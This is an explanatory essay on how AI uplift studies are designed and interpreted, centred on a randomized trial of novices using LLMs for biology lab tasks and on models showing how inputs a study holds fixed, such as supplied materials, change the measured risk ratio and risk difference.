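# How measured AI uplift depends on the inputs a study holds fixed

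## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give one group access to the system, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The method comes from the randomized controlled trial in medicine, in which chance decides which patients receive a drug. Economists and psychologists adopted it long before the development of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

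Most tests of AI systems involve no users. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers on its own, so a high score doesn't show whether people could use the answers. This gap was clear in biology by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti recalled in an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. But it was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work they couldn't do before.

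Governments and AI developers increasingly consult uplift studies when deciding on regulation and release. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, and discussed 16 separate studies with them. Six of the studies were about biology or biological risk, and the rest covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The median study had 110 participants and the largest had nearly 5,000. Seven of the 16 studies aimed at least partly to find out whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm.

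The word "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, compares how four organisations have used it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute tied the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out with AI. Anthropic uses it in much the same way, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement from one model version to the next, which does not involve human performance. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because it implies improvement, while an experiment may find no change or a loss. They cite a trial with experienced software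 developers in which AI access brought no improvement.

Uplift is how much access to an AI system raises or lowers people's performance on a task, relative to a stated comparison.

### Two arms and two ways to compare them

An uplift study compares people who have an AI system (the AI arm) with people who don't (the comparison arm). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, describes the usual comparison arm as having basic internet access but no AI tools. Such a study therefore measures what AI adds beyond what people could already get from the internet.

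A success is hard to interpret without a comparison arm. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) report a small pilot in which volunteers without an AI system completed the laboratory protocol mostly successfully. If the researchers had observed only the AI users, they might have credited the AI with results that people could achieve without it.

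Each participant has two possible results, one with the AI and one without, and researchers cannot observe both. A person who has learned the task with help cannot go back and learn it for the first time alone. Researchers therefore compare groups, and they assign people to them at random so that the groups are similar on average in talent, motivation and everything else. A difference in results larger than chance would readily produce is then evidence that the AI had an effect. Letting people choose their own group would bias the comparison, because those who take up AI early tend to be more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

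Where each participant either succeeds or fails, researchers report the comparison in two forms:

risk ratio = success rate in the AI arm ÷ success rate in the comparison arm

risk difference = success rate in the AI arm − success rate in the comparison arm, in percentage points

A reader who sees only the risk ratio cannot tell a small absolute increase in success from a large one. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.) Suppose 2% of people succeed without the AI and 3% with it. The risk ratio is 1.5 and the risk difference is 1 percentage point. If the rates are 20% and 30%, the ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is 10 percentage points, or ten more successes per hundred people instead of one.

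### Plans, working results and the inputs behind them

Success means different things in planning and execution tasks. In a planning task, participants produce a text, design or answer, such as a written laboratory procedure, that is graded but not carried out. In an execution task, they produce a physical or working result, such as a dish of living cells, that is tested.

Written plans are cheaper and safer to collect than hands-on results, and they make up most of the early public evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier public studies with human participants had mostly set planning and information-retrieval tasks on paper, while hands-on studies were rare and either very small (ten people or fewer) or short. Graded text is also a weaker measure when AI is involved, because a model writes fluently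 and at length. A grader may reward the fluency, which raises scores without any gain in the ability the researchers meant to measure.

Carrying out a plan takes things that no chatbot supplies. A cook with a perfect recipe still needs flour, an oven, an afternoon, and some idea of how the dough should feel. Complementary inputs are the things other than the AI that success requires and that can change how much the AI helps. Researchers have to decide how much of each input their participants get. They hold an input fixed when they set it at the same level for everyone, so that the AI cannot change it.

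Some researchers would include the inputs in the definition of uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues found the concept too loosely defined to measure easily. They suggest that for an unskilled person acting alone with few resources, uplift might simply mean being able to complete a protocol without new equipment and with limited, inferior supplies. A study in a well-equipped laboratory would measure something else, even with the same AI and the same protocol.

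### Red-team exercises and randomized trials

Two study designs are often confused in public discussion. In a red-team exercise, people play an adversary, and experts judge what they produce. The best-known example in this field is Mouton, Lucas and Guest's RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). According to RAND's newsletter summary, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious nonstate actors and planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and an LLM. The teams produced plans, and nobody carried out any part of them.

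The RAND exercise thus included a comparison, and the line between the designs is not sharp. A randomized uplift trial adds control by randomly assigning enough participants, under similar enough conditions, that the average difference between the arms can be attributed to the AI. Paskov and colleagues observe that red-teaming often lacks the structure needed for reliable causal estimates. RAND recruited 15 groups, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. With so few groups, one unusually able team can noticeably shift an average. Walsh concluded that this exercise and another early study were better used to shape future research than to settle the question.

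An advantage of red-team exercises is that participants choose their own route, as an adversary would, and may find a use of the AI that a trial's designers had not thought of. A trial with set tasks can only measure uplift on those tasks. Researchers can also randomly assign people to write plans without having them carry the plans out, and many have.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial so far to combine random assignment with hands-on work in a biology laboratory. The trial lasted from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Righetti, a co-author, says the question behind it was whether novices could use AI to perform laboratory tasks they could not otherwise perform.

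The team recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They received an hourly wage, with a bonus for completing the study. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs before being assigned to an arm, so both arms had the same training. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to the comparison arm, randomizing the morning and afternoon sessions separately. The comparison arm had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the AI arm had the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

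Participants worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, cell culture, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three are the core tasks, which represent the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team chose low-risk materials for every task and gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out which equipment to use, and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. After the liquid-handling task, they could work on several tasks in parallel, but they could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture.

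Participants knew which arm they were in, because a chatbot cannot be hidden from the person using it, but the assessors did not. Participants submitted samples under coded identities, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the arms together before testing. After the sessions had ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because the quantities it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. Such a change would invite suspicion in an unblinded study, but the team made it before learning who had been in which arm.

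Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who succeeded at all three core tasks. Active Site explains in its plain-language account that they chose this measure because someone who fails any one of the tasks fails to make a virus. The measure is a weaker form of end-to-end success, the completion of every required stage, than the phrase suggests. Participants did the three tasks as separate exercises and never had to carry their own product from one to the next.

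Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the money and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial found

Success rates differed greatly between tasks but much less between the arms. The single-task rates come from Active Site's account, and the last row comes from Hong and colleagues.

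| Task | What the assessors tested | AI arm | Comparison arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | Accuracy of small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Health of the cells over several generations | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | Match with the target sequences | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Amount of harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | Closeness to the true quantity | 10% | 7% |
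| All three core tasks | Success at each of the three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI arm did slightly worse on the main measure. Four of its 77 members completed all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the comparison arm, for a risk ratio of 0.79 and a risk difference of about −1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a large loss, no effect and a more than twofold gain. The study found no statistically significant difference, but with so few successes it could have missed a sizeable one.

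The results for single tasks look a little better for the AI. Cell culture comes closest to a clear effect, with 68.8% succeeding in the AI arm and 55.3% in the comparison arm (P = 0.059). The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the AI arm's favour if the AI made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Cell culture narrowly missed that threshold, even though Hong and colleagues tested only for an advantage to the AI arm, which makes such an advantage easier to call significant than the more common two-sided test does, and did not correct for testing several tasks. The risk ratio of 1.25 is a plausible sign that the AI helped, but it is weak evidence on its own.

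Which task the AI helped with most depends on whether success rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The risk difference was largest in cell culture, at about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for virus production. The risk ratio was higher for virus production than for cell culture, at roughly 1.5, though few people succeeded at virus production in either arm.

The AI arm led on two of the three core tasks but trailed on completing all three. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, about 2% of the AI arm and 1% of the comparison arm would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher in both arms. Evidently the same people tended to succeed at multiple tasks, partly because only those who had managed cell culture could attempt virus production. Only nine people completed all three tasks, the study's main measure, so one more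 or one fewer in either arm would have noticeably changed the comparison.

Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people completed each. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site reports that it was ahead at 16 of 17.) Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps, and the 21 steps are not 21 separate confirmations. A statistical model of how far each person got is a better guide. For each of the four tasks, it estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI access helped people advance further. The AI arm also did better on the milestones the team had registered in advance, one partway through each task, except in virus production, where it was slightly behind.

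Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. That seems a fair reading, though the first claim deserves more confidence than the second. The result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examine the participants' conversations with the models to look for reasons.

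*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for stating results carefully, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison and the period. Following this template, the main result is that among adults with almost no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 LLMs in addition to the internet changed the share completing three core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. This statement still omits much of what participants had to work with, because the template leaves those conditions to a closing clause on scope.

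The researchers set the same conditions for both arms. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock, so they did not have to obtain any. They had no teacher or colleague to ask, and could read online forums but not post on them. They had at most 156 hours, in four-hour sessions, and were not allowed to study between sessions. They had little laboratory experience and received four hours of instruction in using an LLM. The 5.2% and 6.6% are success rates under these conditions.

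## How a fixed input changes the estimate

A trial that gives everyone a stocked laboratory and a trial that gives nobody a laboratory can find very different uplift from the same AI system without either being wrong. The size of the gap depends on how the effects of the AI and the laboratory combine.

### Complements and substitutes

Let Y(a, z) be the share of people who succeed at a task. Here a is 1 for people who have the AI and 0 for people who don't, and z is 1 for people who have some other input, such as materials or a teacher, and 0 for people who don't. Uplift is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) among people who have the input and Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) among people who lack it.

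The AI and the other input are complements when the AI adds more for people who have the input:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) > Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

AI and an input are substitutes when the risk difference is smaller in a study that supplies the input than in one that withholds it. If the risk difference is the same either way, the choice to supply or withhold the input doesn't affect the estimate.

A recipe and flour are complements because neither is much use to a baker without the other. A chatbot and a good teacher are more likely to be substitutes. Suppose 10% of people succeed alone, 30% with the AI, 40% with a teacher and 45% with both. The AI then adds 20 percentage points for people without a teacher but only 5 for people with one, because the teacher already answers most of the questions they would have asked the AI.

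Complementarity is mutual, so the input also helps people more when they have the AI. Rearranging the inequality shows this: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) > Y(0,1) − Y(0,0).

### A project in three stages

Take an invented project in which a person has to obtain materials, plan the work and carry it out. Without AI, the chances of success at these stages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Assume that the stages are independent, so that people who succeed at one are no more and no less likely to succeed at another. The chance of finishing the project is then the product:

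0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

An AI system raises the chance of a sound plan to 0.9 and changes nothing else, so that 1.8% of people now finish. Four studies of this one system, each fixing different inputs, would get these results:

| What the study does | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the whole project | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 | 0.8 points |
| Supplies the materials | 5% | 9% | 1.8 | 4 points |
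| Recruits skilled people (carrying out at 0.8) | 8% | 14.4% | 1.8 | 6.4 points |
| Grades only the plan | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points |

The risk ratio stays the same because the stages that the AI does not affect have the same chance of success in both arms and cancel out. The risk difference is the gain in planning, 0.4, multiplied by the chances of success at the other stages the study tests. Removing a stage or making it easier therefore raises the difference, which is fifty times as large for the graded plan as for the whole project.

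Whether two inputs count as complements can depend on whether uplift is measured in points or as a ratio. By the definition above, the AI and the materials are complements, since uplift is 4 points with materials and 0.8 points without. But the ratio is 1.8 in both cases, so someone who compared only ratios might conclude that materials don't change the AI's effect. A claim such as "the AI helps skilled people more" is hard to interpret without knowing whether "more" refers to points or to a ratio.

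The row for skilled people also generously assumes that without AI they plan no better than beginners, when most would plan better. If they already produced a sound plan 85% of the time, the AI would raise their success only from 13.6% to 14.4%, a ratio of 1.06. In this example, the AI helps people more if they have better bench skills, but less if they can already plan well.

Researchers have a practical reason to supply inputs, which is that the study then needs fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold, a study of the whole project would need about 3,400 people in each arm. A study that supplied the materials would need about 635 in each arm, and a study of the plan alone would need about 20. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had 110 participants in total.

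Suppose the AI also doubles people's chance of obtaining materials, from 0.2 to 0.4. Then 3.6% of people finish the whole project with AI, against 1% without it, so the true risk ratio is 3.6. The study that supplies materials still finds 9% against 5%, a ratio of 1.8, because its participants don't have to obtain anything. That is half the true ratio, but the study still overstates the difference, at 4 percentage points when the true gain is 2.6. It would understate the difference as well only if the AI raised the chance of obtaining materials above about 0.56.

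When success rates multiply across stages, so do the uplift ratios. For example, ratios of 2 for obtaining, 1.8 for planning and 1 for carrying out give an overall ratio of 3.6. A study that fixes a stage leaves that stage's ratio out of the product. The estimate is unaffected if the ratio is 1, too low if the AI helps at that stage, and too high if the AI misleads people there.

Economists have a well-known model of production that multiplies in this way. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of other components. In the model, a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill q at a task is the share of the product's full value that can be expected to survive the worker's part in it. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5%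 of its value. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Small differences in skill compound. Ten tasks at 0.95 each preserve about 60% of the value, while ten at 0.99 preserve about 90%. Kremer used this to suggest how modest differences between workers could contribute to enormous differences in income between countries.

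Two features of the model apply to uplift. First, quantity cannot replace quality within a chain. Two mediocre chefs do not make up for the lack of a good one, and ten plans from a chatbot do not make up for unsteady hands. Second, a better worker at one task is worth most to a firm whose other workers are already good, so an AI that improves plans adds the most percentage points for people who would do everything else well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of AI automation, similarly warns that the share of steps open to AI can mislead about its effect on an occupation when the steps depend on one another.

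Kremer's evidence is a set of broad patterns, such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks, and he grants that each pattern may have other causes. The patterns make a multiplicative model plausible for many kinds of work, but they do not show that it fits a laboratory project. Kremer also assumes that different workers make mistakes independently. This assumption is easier to defend in a factory where a different worker does each task than in a trial where one person does every task.

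### The same person at every stage

Whatever makes someone good at planning, such as patience or a scientific education, may also make them good at carrying out the plan. If so, multiplying the average success rates for the two steps gives the wrong answer.

In the study that supplies materials, half of people can plan without AI and one in ten can carry out a plan. If the people who can plan unaided carry out their plans at a rate of 0.2 and the rest never manage it, the average is still 0.1. Without AI, 10% of people succeed (0.5 × 0.2). The AI gives a sound plan to another 40%, but none of them can carry it out, so the success rate stays at 10%. The risk ratio is 1, even though the average rates at both stages and the AI's improvement to planning are the same as before.

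The error can also be in the opposite direction. If people who can plan unaided successfully carry out a plan 5% of the time and the rest do so 15% of the time, success rises from 2.5% to 8.5%, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio depends on how well people who need the AI to make a plan can carry one out, which a study that grades only plans cannot measure.

In the Active Site trial reported by Hong and colleagues, multiplying each arm's success rates at the three core tasks predicts a risk ratio of about 1.7 in favour of the AI, but the observed ratio was 0.79. Chance could explain the gap, but multiplying was wrong anyway because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could start virus production, so the product counts cell culture twice.

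An exact calculation would multiply the share of people who pass the first stage by the share of those people who then pass the second, and so on. The product of these conditional rates always equals the overall success rate for the people observed. But an AI that helps more people through the early stages also changes who reaches the later ones. If the additional people are less able, the later conditional rates fall in the AI arm even though the AI has made nobody worse at those stages.

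The worked example also assumes that every plan that passes is equally usable, no matter who or what wrote it, and that each person has one attempt and no deadline. It further assumes that supplying materials reveals nothing about the method, although a shelf holding exactly the right items is a strong hint. Active Site reduced that problem by including irrelevant items in its inventory.

### When the scarcest input decides

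Multiplication lets an improvement at any stage help a little. In a weakest-link model, output depends only on the scarcest input:

Y = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

The idea comes from nineteenth-century agriculture, where it is called the law of the minimum and named after the chemist Justus von Liebig. A crop short of nitrogen gains nothing from extra water. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the same formula for public goods whose supply equals the smallest individual contribution. For example, a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section.

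The formula also applies to the three-stage project if a single general ability decides success at every stage. In that case, the most able 20% of people can obtain materials, the top 50% can plan, and the top 10% can carry out a plan. Everyone who can carry out a plan can also complete the other two stages, so 10% finish the project. The next table compares this case with the independent stages used earlier. Each cell gives the success rate without AI, then with AI.

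| What the study does | Stages multiply | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the whole project | 1% → 1.8% | 10% → 10% |
| Supplies the materials | 5% → 9% | 10% → 10% |
| Recruits skilled people | 8% → 14.4% | 20% → 20% |
| Supplies materials and recruits skilled people | 40% → 72% | 50% → 80% |
| Grades only the plan | 50% → 90% | 50% → 90% |

When the weakest link determines success, the AI has no effect on the whole project because carrying out is the binding input. Supplying materials changes nothing. Recruiting skilled people raises success to 20% in both arms, but obtaining materials then becomes binding and the AI still adds nothing. The AI raises success, by 30 percentage points, only when a study relaxes both constraints. The risk ratio also depends on which inputs are fixed, since it is 1 in three of the rows, 1.6 in the fourth and 1.8 in the last.

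Grading the plan gives the same 40 points in both columns. Researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the AI would nearly double the number of people who finish or leave it unchanged.

The Active Site results lie between the two models' predictions. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest task rate in each arm, predicts that 12% of the comparison arm and 16% of the AI arm would complete all three core tasks. Multiplying the task rates predicts 1% and 2%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, but there were only nine successes in total, so this comparison is rough at best.

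The best direct tests of the weakest-link model come from farming. *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response* (Grimm, Paris and Williams) compared the model with smooth curves on five sets of crop data. The model outperformed the curves for wheat, corn and cotton, but the results were inconclusive for silage and sugar beets. *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* (Berck and Helfand) points out that such results come from homogeneous plots, whereas econometricians usually assume that yields respond smoothly.

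Trial participants differ in their binding input. Some lack knowledge, others dexterity, and others time. An AI may do nothing for most participants but greatly help the few whose binding input is knowledge, and the average will still show a modest gain. As a study relaxes the other inputs, knowledge becomes the binding input for more people, so the average gain rises gradually even if each person's result changes abruptly.

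Economists now apply the same reasoning to AI and growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that weak links restrain an AI-driven growth explosion. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that although large gains have to wait until AI has automated most of the weak links, damaging a single link can do great harm. This exception matters for studies of misuse, because the weakest-link argument is much less reason to expect limited uplift for someone who only has to break a link in another person's chain than for someone who has to complete a chain of difficult steps.

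### Effects with other inputs fixed, and total effects

So far the other inputs have mostly stayed where the study put them. Outside a study people adjust: they may buy better equipment because the AI has convinced them that a project is feasible, or skip a course because they expect the AI to answer their questions. Economists separate the effect of a change with everything else held fixed from its total effect once people have adjusted:

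dY/dA = ∂Y/∂A + Σ (∂Y/∂z)(dz/dA)

Y is the outcome, A is access to the AI, and z stands for each of the other inputs in turn. The term ∂Y/∂A is the effect of the AI with the other inputs fixed. The term dz/dA is how much people change an input because they have the AI, and ∂Y/∂z is how much the outcome changes with that input. The sum runs over all the inputs people can adjust.

AI access in a trial is all or nothing, so differences replace the derivatives. In the worked example, when the AI improved plans and also doubled the chance of obtaining materials from 0.2 to 0.4, success rose from 1% to 3.6%. Of those 2.6 percentage points, 0.8 came from better plans with the chance of obtaining materials held at 0.2, and the other 1.8 came from doubling that chance.

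The adjustment can be positive or negative. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others, which makes those tasks more productive too. A study that set separate hours for planning and bench work would prevent participants from moving time between them. Active Site let participants divide their sessions among tasks largely as they liked, so its estimate includes any such gain. The estimate also includes a shift in the opposite direction, since Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm made fewer internet searches than the comparison arm.

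The distinction is well established in research on schools. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *On The Specification and Estimation of The Production Function for Cognitive Achievement*, treat a child's achievement as the cumulative result of family inputs, school inputs and innate ability. The estimated effect of extra school spending with family inputs held fixed can therefore differ from the effect of a spending policy, because parents may change their own inputs in response.

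Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013) observed both in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores*. In rural Andhra Pradesh, India, a lottery gave 100 of 200 government primary schools a grant worth about $3 per pupil in each of two years. The schools spent most of the money on notebooks, writing materials and other things that parents could also buy.

The first grant was unexpected and came around two months into the school year, after parents had done most of their buying. Household spending did not change detectably. Pupils in the grant schools finished the year 0.09 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.08 ahead in language, both statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread.) These differences are close to the grant's effect with household spending held fixed.

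By the second year parents expected the grant, and according to field reports many waited to see what the school would provide before buying anything themselves. Households cut their own spending by an estimated 76 cents for each dollar of grant. The grant's estimated effect on test scores that year was only 0.02 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Schools spent the money on much the same things in both years, but in the second year parents had time to adjust their own spending.

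The evidence on spending is stronger than the evidence on learning. Household spending clearly fell between the two years, but the confidence interval for the second-year effect on scores runs from −0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which includes the average first-year gain of 0.085. Das and colleagues caution that they have not proved that the fall in spending removed the benefit, since parents, pupils and teachers may also have changed their effort. They did check some rival explanations, and found that teachers were absent no more often in the second year and that other programmes they ran in the same setting did not lose their effect as the novelty wore off.

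Their non-experimental data from Zambia suggest the same conclusion. The government gave every school a fixed, well-publicised grant, so schools with fewer pupils got more per pupil, but their test scores did not improve more. Households spent less where the grant per pupil was higher, almost enough to offset it. Schools that received unpredictable extra funds did improve their test scores, by about 0.10 standard deviations. But only four of the 34 schools with household data had received such funds, so there is little evidence on how parents responded to them.

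People cut back only on what the new input can replace. In a parallel experiment in Andhra Pradesh by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, which Das and colleagues cite, an extra teacher had the same effect in both years. Parents with little schooling could buy notebooks but could not do a teacher's work. For AI, this suggests looking first at inputs that do the same job as AI, such as courses, textbooks and advice from colleagues.

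Even with random assignment, the meaning of an experimental result depends on whether people had time to adjust their other inputs, as Das and colleagues note. Active Site's participants had little room to do so during eight weeks with fixed sessions, stocked shelves and no outside help.

### Overstated and understated uplift

Fixing an input can distort an estimate because the study may set the input at a level that people outside the study do not have, and because the AI cannot then change that level.

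When a study fixes an input at an unrealistic level, the direction of the error depends on whether the input complements the AI or substitutes for it. The study overstates the gain in percentage points if it supplies a complement that people would normally lack, or withholds a substitute that they would normally have. It understates the gain if it withholds a complement that they would normally have, or gives both arms a substitute such as an expert instructor. The risk ratio is less affected by this error, which is a good reason to report it. If the stages are independent and their probabilities of success multiply, the ratio stays the same when a study changes an input to a stage the AI doesn't affect. The ratio changes when the input affects the same stage as the AI, because people who already plan well, or have an instructor to plan with, gain little from an AI that helps with planning.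 If the stages are dependent, or the weakest stage determines the outcome, the ratio can be wrong whichever stage the input affects.

Fixing an input stops people from adjusting it, and the resulting error depends on how they would have adjusted it. A study understates uplift if the AI would have helped people get more of a useful input, and overstates it if the AI would have led them to cut back on that input. This error affects the risk ratio even when the stages are independent. It can also be in the opposite direction from the error caused by the level at which the input is fixed. This happened in the study that supplied materials, which reported too low a ratio and too large a difference.

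Active Site's stocked laboratory probably increased, in percentage points, any effect the AI had on the bench work, but it also meant the estimate left out any help the AI might have given in finding and paying for a laboratory. The ban on human help could have raised or lowered the estimate. A colleague might have made the AI redundant by answering the same questions, or might have shown a novice how to act on its advice, and no comparison in the trial can show which of these would have happened.

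## Materials and facilities

Participants in the Active Site trial started with much of what a novice would normally have to find. Besides the stocked laboratory, Hong and colleagues supplied both arms with cells to grow and ready-made pieces of DNA to assemble. A sequencing service checked the DNA participants made and returned results within 24 hours. For virus production, the team provided finished DNA, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt that step. Participants did not have to raise money, find premises, place orders or wait for deliveries.

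### What the trial left out

Hong and colleagues list among their trial's limitations that it left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one workflow, and that some tasks, especially assembling DNA, were simpler than their real equivalents. They describe their results as evidence about separate laboratory skills. The results do not show that participants "could independently establish a functional laboratory" or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources.

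That warning is mainly against reading too much into success, since the nine people who completed all three core tasks worked in a laboratory they did not have to obtain themselves. Leaving out that step also limits the null result, because the trial could not detect whether AI helps people get a laboratory.

The cell culture results illustrate how large the errors could be. Suppose one novice in ten could obtain a laboratory and materials without AI, and these novices would succeed at cell culture at the same rates as the trial's participants. The one-in-ten figure is invented, as are AI's effects on it in the last two rows.

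| Chance of obtaining a laboratory and materials | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain for everyone, as in the trial | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.6 points |
| 10% with or without AI | 5.5% | 6.9% | 1.25 | 1.4 points |
| 10% without AI, 15% with AI | 5.5% | 10.3% | 1.87 | 4.8 points |
| 10% without AI, 7% with AI | 5.5% | 4.8% | 0.87 | −0.7 points |

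If the AI has no effect on the chance of obtaining a laboratory, the trial's ratio is correct but its difference is ten times too large. If the AI raises that chance from 10% to 15%, the true ratio is 1.5 times the trial's, but the true difference is still only about a third of the trial's. In the last row, the AI lowers the overall chance of success even though it helps with the laboratory work. That could happen if a chatbot led people to seek unsuitable equipment, or if it correctly told them how much the project would cost and they gave up.

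The trial doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. The risk ratio on the main measure was 0.79, so an AI that improved people's chance of getting a laboratory by about 27% would have made the two arms equal. People who can get a laboratory are also likely to be better trained than the trial's novices, so their success rates at the bench would differ too. Some researchers have asked people to write acquisition plans and graded them, but this tests how well people plan, not whether they could carry out the plans.

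A study can supply an input but not enough of it. If the team had not lowered the pass mark for virus production, the small quantities it supplied could have kept almost everyone from passing, however good the AI's advice was, and the trial would then have found little benefit from AI.

### Choosing from an inventory

The trial did keep one part of acquisition, which was deciding what to request from the inventory.

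In the DNA-assembly task, the AI arm made its first requests sooner than the comparison arm but requested the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' frequent errors in analysing DNA sequences and recommending particular fragments and supplies, which the task required. The AI arm was slightly ahead at requesting correct materials in all three tasks where the team recorded requests, but in DNA assembly this lead was much smaller than its lead in making first requests.

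A quick first request is more useful when mistakes do little harm. In the trial, a participant who made a wrong request lost some time but no money. Someone who has to buy supplies and wait for them loses both, so a confident but wrong shopping list could leave them worse off than a slow search would. But people spending their own money also have more reason to check a chatbot's advice before acting on it. The trial's result on requests therefore can't be applied to a setting where supplies cost money, and it is hard to say even in which direction it would change.

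An inventory makes it easier to choose items, even when it includes irrelevant ones. Participants had to recognise the right items and could look up any name they didn't know. Without a list, they would have had to come up with the names themselves, which a chatbot can do in seconds. The list may therefore have helped the comparison arm more than the AI arm and hidden some of the AI's benefit. Participants' requests are also an imperfect guide to what they used.

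### Laboratories that replace hands

Active Site supplied the benches, but participants had to do the work by hand. Some laboratories now use robots for much of that work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. The project aimed to lower the cost of making a standard test protein in a mixture of cell components instead of living cells.

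OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed a batch of mixtures, and software rejected any that the machines could not run. Robots prepared, incubated and measured the rest, and the results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next batch. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures in total. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports 29,527 of them in the project's six rounds, which took six months. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the lowest published cost of $698.

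In an earlier project, people did most of the bench work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for assembling and copying DNA, and scientists carried them out. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

OpenAI's partners also built a robot that follows instructions in plain English, and compared its work with people's. One of GPT-5's early improvements raised the yield 2.39-fold when people did the work and 2.13-fold when the robot did, but the robot's absolute yields were about ten times lower. So if people went from 100 bacterial colonies to 239, a gain of 139, the robot would go from about 10 to 21, a gain of 11. This experiment compared two procedures, not people with and without AI, but it shows that a change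 of facility can greatly change the absolute gain while hardly changing the ratio.

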